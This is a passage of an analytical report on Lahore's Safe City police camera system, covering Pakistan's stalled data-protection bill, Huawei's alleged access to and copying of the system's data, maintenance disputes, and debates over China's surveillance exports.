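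The 2023 draft data-protection law has finished consultation but had not passed both houses of parliament by March 2026, according to Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026). Saifullah Khan was still calling for its enactment in August. In a November speech on the government's plans for digital trust, the IT minister, Shaza Fatima Khawaja, spoke about encryption keys, secure systems, public awareness and a security framework that the cabinet had approved in August, according to The Express Tribune's *Cybersecurity key to achieving Digital Pakistan vision* (2026). The newspaper's account does not mention a data-protection law, and there is no sign that parliament had passed one by early December.

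The security framework could still help the PSCA, because the government plans to apply it in the provinces too. Its baseline standards may prevent another break-in like the one at Islamabad's Safe City, but they do not cover whether an intelligence officer should be allowed to see a woman's address.

Pakistan passed a law that helps government bodies share data, the Digital Nation Pakistan Act 2025, without first passing a data-protection law. The act created the Pakistan Digital Authority, which operates under the IT ministry, according to *Pakistan Digital Authority to oversee data governance under proposed national policy* (Khan, 2026). The ministry's Data Governance Policy of 2026 relies on this authority for enforcement. Ullah (2026), in *A data policy without a spine*, praises the policy's promises, including a right for people to know who in the government has looked at their data.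 But the policy acknowledges that the data-protection law is still to come, and Ullah objects that until it passes, nobody has the legal power to enforce those rights.

The policy may not apply to Lahore's cameras, because the PSCA is a provincial body. Dunya News' *Regulatory authority planned to oversee data governance in federal institutions* (2026) reports that the policy requires each federal agency to appoint a chief data officer.

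### The dispute over the bill

Critics of the cameras want a data-protection law, but many of them object to the bill as drafted. Ali wrote in 2021 that MMfD, in a preliminary report on the version then under discussion, had argued that the law should cover government departments and autonomous agencies as well as banks and phone companies, with extra checks for children's information. Ali found that the bill borrowed heavily from the European Union's data-protection rules but gave state institutions many exemptions. Ahmed thought the 2020 draft would not deal with the risks of mass surveillance even if it passed.

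Some exemption for the police is reasonable, because detectives can't ask a suspect for consent or warn them that they are under investigation. But an exemption can cover a particular task rather than the whole organisation. Police could keep an inquiry secret and still have to log who opened the footage and delete it afterwards.

The Digital Rights Foundation's *Personal Data Protection Bill Summary Table* reviews a draft that closely matches the 2023 version. DRF asks for precise definitions of "national interest" and "public order", terms it says undermine consent to transfers of data abroad. A nearby clause, which may matter more for the PSCA, would require the proposed regulator to devise a mechanism for sharing sensitive data with the government for public order or national security. The clause limits such sharing to what "applicable law" requires, but the PSCA's own act sets no conditions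 on intelligence access, so the limit would have to come from other law.

DRF also doubts the independence of the regulator, the National Commission for Personal Data Protection. The draft calls the commission autonomous but puts it under the federal government's administrative control. The government could issue binding policy directives to the commission, write rules under the law and veto the commission's cooperation with foreign regulators. But the directives could not contradict the law. The commission would also be federal while the PSCA is provincial, although that separation offers less protection when the same party governs in both Islamabad and Lahore.

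The government has given a clearer reason for requiring data to be stored inside Pakistan. According to Hanif (2026), in *Geopolitics spurs data localisation*, it wants to bring home 90 per cent of the data now held overseas, after 253 cyberattacks in 2026. The draft would confine "critical personal data" to servers in the country. DRF objects that the definition is unclear and could obstruct transfers abroad. The category includes data retained by a "public service provider", which could easily cover police footage. But the PSCA already stores its recordings in Lahore, and local storage would not have stopped an insider from copying them there.

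Saifullah Khan considers the 2023 draft a sound foundation and says that political will is missing. His case is partly commercial, because foreign companies often need legal safeguards before they send personal data to Pakistan. DRF objects to the text itself. Even the current draft would give people filmed by the PSCA rights they do not have now, but a regulator that takes directions from ministers might be slow to use its powers against the police.

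### One leaked picture under two laws

Suppose a woman in Lahore learns that a police camera's picture of her in a car is circulating on WhatsApp. She wants to see what the Punjab Safe Cities Authority (PSCA) holds about her, have it deleted and be compensated.

Under current law, her best route to the recording is the Punjab Transparency and Right to Information Act 2013. It covers statutory bodies created under provincial law, such as the PSCA, and lets people inspect documents and obtain electronic copies. The authority would probably reply, as Kamran Khan did, that the material is sensitive. The barrister Yasir Latif Hamdani told Ali that people in Islamabad who sought Safe City footage of two kidnappings failed because of security exemptions in the federal information law.

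To get the recording deleted, she could cite the 2018 protocols, under which the PSCA should not keep it longer than necessary. The protocols also oblige organisations to correct inaccurate data on request, but this would not help her because the picture is accurate. According to Chambers, she could ask the telecoms regulator to block the image online or have it destroyed. This would not remove copies already saved on people's phones.

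Compensation would be hardest to get. She can complain to the Federal Investigation Agency, but prosecutors would have to identify the leaker and prove dishonest intent, and a conviction would bring the leaker a fine or prison without compensating her. If she sued the PSCA, it could plead good faith. Chambers reported no known administrative fines in Pakistan for breaching an individual's privacy as of January 2026. It also reported no dedicated privacy litigation, a slight overstatement given Salman Sufi's petition.

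The 2023 draft would help her most by letting her ask the PSCA to confirm that it held her data and to show it to her. Once the PSCA knew of the leak, it would normally have to notify her and the commission within 72 hours and describe the likely consequences. That duty would do little if the PSCA denied that any leak had occurred, as it did in 2019. According to Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025), the commission could then call for information from the PSCA, so the PSCA would no longer be the only body able to examine its records.

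She could also ask the PSCA to erase the recording without undue delay. The PSCA might answer that it needed the recording for its legal functions, and the draft allows even sensitive data to be processed on that ground. She could then complain to the commission. The draft requires complainants to certify that they have not taken the matter to any other forum or court, so a woman who had gone to the police first might be unable to complain. The draft also has no provision for collective claims, so several couples from the same leak would have to complain separately.

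The draft sets a maximum fine of $125,000 for unlawful disclosure, rising to $500,000 for sensitive data and $1 million for critical data. An intimate picture might not count as sensitive, because the draft's list of sensitive data leaves out data about a person's sex life, which Punjab's 2018 protocols include. DRF has asked for sex and sexual orientation to be added. The picture could still qualify as critical data because a public body held it.

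These fines would not necessarily go to her, and neither the penalties in DRF's table nor the rights that Chambers lists include compensation. If she sued, the PSCA's immunity would probably remain an obstacle. Under Article 143 of the constitution, a valid federal law normally prevails over a conflicting provincial one, but the draft says that its provisions "shall not contravene any other law on the subject". The PSCA could argue that this wording preserves its immunity.

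### What Punjab could change now

Most of the safeguards critics propose, such as deletion deadlines, access logs and outside audits, do not require an act of parliament. The PSCA can make regulations under its founding act, and the provincial government can make rules.

The simplest first step would be a deadline for deleting footage. The 24-hour limit that Sufi and Nighat Dad suggested in their 2019 campaign is probably too short for police cameras, since victims may report a crime days later and investigators have to collect the footage in person. A limit of some weeks, with an exception for open cases, would be easier to defend. The deadline should also cover copies held by other agencies, because deleting the original doesn't remove a clip saved on an investigator's computer.

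Logs would need to record each viewing and download by PSCA staff and intelligence officers, along with the case that justified it. The 2018 protocols already provide for written decisions on sharing. The federal communications ministry has also already approved procedures for giving investigators motorway footage, as a Lahore High Court judge noted in a ruling covered by The Express Tribune. Ahmed wants a broader framework that sets out where Safe City authorities store data and who makes decisions about it.

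The province could also make the independent audits in its protocols compulsory and publish the results. An auditor could compare a sample of downloads with case files, which would test the PSCA's assurances without revealing anyone's footage. Removing the good-faith immunity would take longer, because the assembly would have to amend the act.

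## Huawei's access and China's surveillance exports

Audits and deletion deadlines would bind the PSCA's own staff, but Huawei built the Lahore system and held the contract to maintain it. Critics make three complaints, each needing different evidence: that Huawei could have reached the PSCA's data, that it did take data, and that the system cannot run without the company. A working login would show that Huawei could reach the data. Theft is harder to prove and would require something like a record of files leaving Lahore. Dependence is unrelated to spying and would be evident if cameras stayed broken until Huawei fixed them.

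### Wi-Fi cards in the camera cabinets

PSCA staff discovered Wi-Fi cards behind other components in the 1,800 cabinets Huawei had installed to hold the cameras' supporting equipment. In 2017 the authority asked Huawei to remove the cards because someone might misuse them, and Huawei did. The BBC later revealed the episode, and Daily Pakistan summarised its findings in *Huawei WiFi modules removed from Safe City's surveillance system*.

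A Wi-Fi card lets a nearby phone or laptop connect to the equipment, so an engineer can diagnose a fault without opening the cabinet. An intruder who had the password or knew of a flaw in the card's software might connect the same way and try to get into the wider network. But Wi-Fi normally reaches only tens of metres, so the intruder would have to stand near the cabinet or leave a device there. The cards alone would not have let anyone in China watch Lahore.

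The PSCA told the BBC that Huawei had mentioned the cards in its bidding documents, though a source involved in the project suggested the reference was unclear. Huawei's spokesman called the affair a "misunderstanding" and said the cards were there to provide diagnostic information. Two people who had worked on the project doubted this, saying that Huawei had never supplied an app for using the Wi-Fi link and that engineers could already manage the cabinets remotely over the main network.

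Their objection weakens Huawei's explanation, because it is odd to fit diagnostic cards across a city and not supply the software to use them, though an abandoned feature could also explain this. It also makes the cards matter less, because a company that can already manage the cabinets over the main network has little need for a radio link to them from the street. According to one source, Huawei removed the cards before anyone could test whether they were exploitable. Akbar Nasir Khan said that Huawei had responded promptly and that the project's security was not under threat.

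Remote management is the more important kind of access, and the PSCA has partly confirmed that Huawei has it. Khan's successor, Kamran Khan, said that Huawei had access only to the city's cameras and held no other data, according to Dawn's *Huawei denies allegations of spying in Pakistan* (2021). He offered this as reassurance, but most critics of the system worry about pictures of people in the street, so it is reassuring only if he meant access for repairs and not to the video itself.

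Huawei could therefore probably have accessed at least some of the system while maintaining it, as most suppliers of such networks could. Muhammad Zaman Khan, who directs a law and policy centre at Denning Law School, asked in Geo News who outside Pakistan could currently log in. He argued that the way Pakistan buys these systems could allow a backdoor in the future, whether or not one had ever existed. The PSCA could answer much of this by publishing which supplier accounts exist and what each can access, but it does not appear to have done so.

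### The copy in Suzhou

The allegation that Huawei took data comes from a former subcontractor, Business Efficiency Solutions (BES), a small software company in Buena Park, California. BES sued Huawei in a California federal court in August 2021. According to Arab News' *Huawei accused of stealing trade secrets, spying in Pakistan* (2021), BES says that it designed eight software systems for the Lahore project, and that Huawei kept its confidential designs, did not pay for some of the software and reused its trade secrets in other cities. BES made the claim about a backdoor in the same commercial lawsuit.

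The alleged backdoor is in the Data Exchange System, software that lets police search many agencies' records in one place. BES's list of the system's sources, quoted in Commsrisk's *Huawei Accused of Using ‘Backdoor’ to Spy on Pakistan*, includes criminal records, police case files, foreigner registrations, customs and vehicle records, the tax authority's database and NADRA's identity database. Anyone who could search all of these could link a number plate to a name and tax record, which would reveal more than video does.

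BES says it installed the system at the PPIC3 in Lahore. It says that in March 2017 two senior Huawei officials, based in Shenzhen and Dubai, arrived unannounced and demanded a duplicate of it in a Huawei laboratory in China, with full access to the Lahore data. BES asked Huawei to get written approval from the PPIC3. Huawei allegedly replied that a test needed no approval, and threatened to withhold payments and end the contracts. Huawei later said that Pakistan had approved, and BES built the duplicate in Suzhou, China. ProPakistani reported that a BES representative, Mr Nawaz, said in an interview that Huawei had refused to show any evidence of the approval.

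Huawei agrees that there was a copy but says it was a test version, "physically isolated from the customer's live network", and that live data could not be extracted from it. Adrian Nish, head of threat intelligence in the cyber division of the British defence company BAE Systems, told the same reporters that suppliers quite often build a duplicate while developing a system, but that the two "should not talk to each other". The dispute is therefore mostly about whether the copy in Suzhou was connected to the system in Lahore.

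There is little published evidence that the duplicate in China was connected to the Lahore data. Nawaz's email to Huawei, which BES attached to its complaint, asks for the centre's consent to the "transfer of this technology" out of the PPIC3. This supports BES's account that Huawei wanted a copy and that BES was uneasy about it. But the email concerns moving software, and Huawei admits that a version of the software was in China. BES alleges that the duplicate could reach the Lahore data and, having built it, should know. However, it makes its central allegation, that Huawei extracted data, "on information and belief", a phrase that American lawyers use for things their client believes but does not know first-hand.

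Isolating the test system in Suzhou from the live network would prevent people there from reading Lahore's records as police updated them, but an engineer could still copy a batch of real records into it by hand. Developers sometimes do this because invented records lack the errors found in real ones. Huawei has not said in its published statements whether it used real or invented records.

The PSCA's Kamran Khan said his teams had found no evidence of data theft, though they were still checking, and that a third-party audit had found none either. He said the authority had put "a data security check on Huawei after this issue", which suggests that this check did not exist when BES built the copy. Dawn's report doesn't name the auditor or describe what the audit covered. An inspection of the connections in use in 2021 could easily miss one that Huawei had closed years before.

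Perhaps more importantly, Khan also said that the PSCA had received only three of the seven software systems it was due. There may have been little for Huawei to take if the Data Exchange System was not among the three, or was not yet carrying live records in 2017, though BES says the system was installed.

BES has a commercial interest in the dispute. It had stopped operating and had no revenue when it sued. Huawei had started arbitration against it in Islamabad in September 2018 and says it won an interim order there, in a company statement in Trade Chronicle's *Huawei*. Eric Priezkalns of Commsrisk, a site about risk in the telecoms industry, is no defender of Huawei, but he warns that lawyers sometimes put scandalous claims into court filings to press the other side to settle, and thinks this may be an example. This is a reason to want documents before believing BES, but not to dismiss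 it. As the subcontractor that installed the software, BES is one of the few witnesses in a position to know, and Huawei and the PSCA also have reputations to protect.

Neither the California suit nor the Islamabad arbitration appears to have produced a public finding on the backdoor. Both sides agree that a copy exists in China, but the live connection is an allegation, and nobody has shown publicly that Huawei took any data.

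### When the cameras stopped working

The evidence that the system depends on Huawei is much better, because PSCA officials have described this dependence themselves. In January 2020 about 4,000 of Lahore's cameras, roughly half, were offline. Huawei had stopped maintenance on 1 December 2019 because payment was late, according to Dawn's *Half of Lahore no more on Safe City radar* (2020). The areas without coverage included those around the Lahore High Court and the Ali Hajvery shrine, both of which terrorists had attacked before. Electronic traffic ticketing had also almost stopped.

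Huawei acted much like any unpaid contractor, and the funding shortage originated in Lahore. An official told Dawn that the finance department had not released Rs266 million set aside for the company, although a government committee had approved the payment months earlier. The official linked the shortage to a struggle for control of the PSCA, which the home department had tried and failed to take over from the police in 2019. The provincial finance secretary disputed this and said his department had already released a large amount.

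Two years later, the PSCA was blaming Huawei for failing to repair the system. Dawn reported that 2,500 of 7,678 cameras were out of action in September 2022, along with almost all of the 1,000 facial recognition cameras and 64 of the 66 electronic message boards on the roads. Kamran Khan said Huawei was contractually bound to make the repairs, and told Ilyas (2022), in *Two years on, safe city cameras still inoperative*, that it had "reneged" on a five-year maintenance agreement. Another official said it had raised its service rate by 300 per cent, according to The Express Tribune's *Lahore's safe city scheme partially blinded by technical glitches*.

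Some of the PSCA's troubles had nothing to do with Huawei. An official quoted in Dawn's *Absence of MD leaves PSCA in a shambles* blamed poor maintenance by the authority's own managers and technical team for faults in more than 30 to 40 per cent of the cameras, and said others went dark in power cuts because their batteries were faulty. Dawn's *Modern policing project in Punjab losing steam* reports that Khan, on another occasion, also blamed frequent power cuts. Not every dead camera is therefore evidence of dependence on China. Stronger evidence is that the PSCA knew about thousands of faults for years and could not get them repaired until it had reached an agreement with Huawei.

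Those terms were surprisingly good for Punjab. Dawn reported that under the PSCA's settlement with Huawei, the province would pay nothing extra and the company would do the maintenance at the original exchange rate of Rs104 to the dollar, less than half the rate by then. Huawei presumably had reason to give way, since a partly working system in Lahore was a poor advertisement for its products elsewhere. China's consul general attended the signing, which is unusual for a maintenance contract and suggests that the Chinese government cared about the outcome.

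Even then, the repairs had to wait for a shipment of Huawei equipment due on 21 June 2023. The police promised 6,500 working cameras by 14 August, according to The Express Tribune's *Chinese firm to repair PSCA cameras* (2023), and were repairing only 500 more by other means. A year later, about a third of Lahore's cameras were still not working.

Ahmed treats this as a question of digital sovereignty, meaning a country's control over the technology it relies on. He argues that relying on Huawei gives significant power to a foreign entity, and that Pakistan needs safeguards against a supplier taking its systems down. The failures also affected privacy. In 2022 Kamran Khan told Dawn that they had led the PSCA to identify 137,000 locations it could watch through private cameras in streets, parks, shopping malls and offices. The maintenance dispute had thus given the authority a reason to watch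 places its own cameras did not cover, though it promised to protect residents' privacy.

### A loan in Islamabad, a tender in Lahore

Foreign analysts often place Pakistan's Safe Cities within the Digital Silk Road, the part of China's Belt and Road programme that covers telecoms, data and surveillance technology. The Islamabad and Lahore systems fit that description in different ways.

The interior ministry signed the Islamabad contract with Huawei in December 2009, nearly four years before China announced the Belt and Road. A cheap loan from the state-owned Exim Bank of China covered $118.5 million of the $124.7 million price. The loan expired before the final inspection, so Huawei was not paid the last 5 per cent. The company went to the Islamabad High Court, which found in October 2023 that the ministry had delayed the payment without justification. *ECC flays ministry over court appeal*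 (Bhutta, 2025) reports that a cabinet committee has since approved the money.

Punjab held a tender for the Lahore system and paid Huawei from provincial funds, so a slow finance department could leave the company unpaid. Punjab was freer to choose a supplier than a buyer using a Chinese loan to pay a Chinese company, who has little reason to look elsewhere. Accounts conflict on how much choice it had. BES says in its suit that Huawei beat Western competitors including Motorola Solutions and Nokia, but the official who spoke to Usman in 2016 described a single bidder. Both accounts could be right if the other companies dropped out before making final offers, though that is only a guess.

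### The case that China exports authoritarian policing

The strongest accusation comes from an article by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, which argues that Safe Cities have "effectively installed much of the Xinjiang digital security system" in Pakistani cities, including Lahore. Xinjiang is the region where China has subjected Uyghurs and other Muslims to mass surveillance and detention. The wider argument is that China helps its companies sell powerful surveillance tools cheaply to governments with few checks on their power, and that these tools make policing in those countries more authoritarian while giving China markets, influence and perhaps data.

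The first part of this argument only partly fits Lahore. Huawei supplied face recognition and number-plate cameras and cut its price, but the cheap loans that the Lowy article describes paid for Islamabad's system. The comparison with Xinjiang also goes too far. Besides cameras, policing there has relied on checkpoints, phone searches and mass detention, which were not part of Huawei's contract with Punjab.

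The main evidence on who buys Huawei's Safe City systems is *Watching Huawei's "Safe Cities"* (2019), by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. It identified 73 agreements in 52 countries. The American group Freedom House rated the countries behind 44 per cent of the agreements "partly free" on average, and those behind another 27 per cent "not free". CSIS also found that Pakistan had signed more of these agreements than any other country.

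The total of 71 per cent is only slightly higher than chance would suggest, since Freedom House's 2018 report rated about 30 per cent of all countries partly free and 25 per cent not free. Most of the excess was in the partly free group, which included Pakistan. CSIS found that a country's income predicted a purchase about as well as its freedom rating did. The CSIS count also includes memoranda of understanding, some of which may never have led to a working system.

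For Lahore, the weakest part of the argument is that buying the tools leads to harsher policing. Critics fear that footage will be used against protesters there, but no case has been documented, and the intelligence officers in the control room belong to Pakistani agencies, which had wide powers long before Huawei arrived. In *The Role of Safe Cities in Increasing Public Safety*, a student paper from a Lahore university, Anwar, Waqar and colleagues (2021) point out that Pakistan has competing parties and devolves power to its provinces, whereas China is a one-party state. They conclude that Pakistan should adapt the technology and introduce strict accountability measures. That is sensible, but competition between parties has not produced such measures so far. Rival parties have governed Punjab since 2016, and all of them kept the cameras without passing strict rules for their use.

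China's gains are easier to see. CSIS warned in 2019 that high replacement costs could lock buyers in, and Lahore came close to this when it had to wait for Huawei's spare parts. It is unclear whether China also gained data, because the allegation about Suzhou is unresolved.

### Local demand and British advice

Many researchers reply that this argument overstates China's role, because the buyers wanted the systems anyway. Islamabad's project followed the Marriott bombing, and Business Recorder reported that Shahbaz Sharif cited terrorism, extremism and street crime when Punjab signed with Huawei. If Motorola and Nokia did compete for Lahore, the city might well have had a camera network without any Chinese company, perhaps a smaller or more expensive one.

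Arup, the PSCA's British adviser, also had a large part in the design. Its teams in London, Frankfurt, Hong Kong and Melbourne worked with NESPAK, a Pakistani engineering consultancy. Arup says it designed an integrated communications and surveillance system and tested the technology against international standards. It also introduced the software layer through which the PSCA's applications exchange data with other government systems, so the idea of linking police cameras to state databases did not come only from China through Huawei.

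Arup's role is weak evidence that the system was safe or restrained. Arup's account of the project covers reliability, traffic and women's safety but does not mention privacy. Western advice can improve a surveillance system technically without changing the legal limits on its use.

Huawei's marketing also partly shapes local demand. CSIS found a Huawei presentation claiming that violent crime in an unnamed city had fallen by 15 per cent and "citizen satisfaction" had risen from 60.2 to 98.3 per cent. In Kenya, Huawei claimed that crime had fallen by 46 per cent in 2015 in the areas its systems covered, but police figures showed a smaller fall in Nairobi and a slight increase in Mombasa. A government that sincerely wants to reduce crime may still buy the wrong system because the supplier exaggerated its effects.

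China also has an interest in Pakistani policing that most exporters lack, because many of its citizens work in Pakistan and militants have attacked them. Alam (2026) reports in *Punjab to Install Panic Buttons at Chinese Residences and Worksites* that the PSCA decided in July 2026 to expand a panic-button scheme for Chinese nationals. Pakistan's and China's demands for security therefore overlap, and it is hard to say how much each contributed to any one project.

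### Chinese suppliers in Punjab now

Punjab has begun to rely less on Huawei for its street cameras. According to ProPakistani's *Punjab to Establish Smart Safe Cities in 98 Tehsils* (2026), the province gave Pakistan's National Radio and Telecommunication Corporation (NRTC) the contract for systems in 98 tehsils, the subdivisions of its districts, with a deadline of 31 December 2026. A Pakistani contractor is easier to reach for repairs but may still use foreign equipment, and the privacy problems inside the PSCA would be the same with any supplier.

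Chinese companies are still finding work elsewhere. Karachi's planned network will use face recognition from Hikvision, a Chinese camera maker, Muhammad Zaman Khan wrote in Geo News. The government is also installing more than 12,000 cameras in Punjab's prisons under a Rs5 billion project due for completion by March 2027. In September 2026 a Chinese delegation proposed an AI-based content management system for the project's central control room, at a meeting that NRTC managers also attended, according to The Express Tribune's *Punjab jails to get AI-powered security system* (2026). The proposal was not yet a contract. The cameras will cover barracks, hospitals and kitchens, so prisoners will be even less able to avoid them than drivers are in Lahore.

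In August 2026, Punjab and Huawei agreed to expand their cooperation on AI, and Chief Minister Maryam Nawaz announced plans for a Punjab Data Lake, according to The Express Tribune's *Punjab, Huawei to expand AI cooperation* (2026). A data lake is a central store that holds records from many sources in their original form. If police or identity records will go into it, Punjab will need to decide beforehand who can log in and whether any supplier may keep a test copy abroad.
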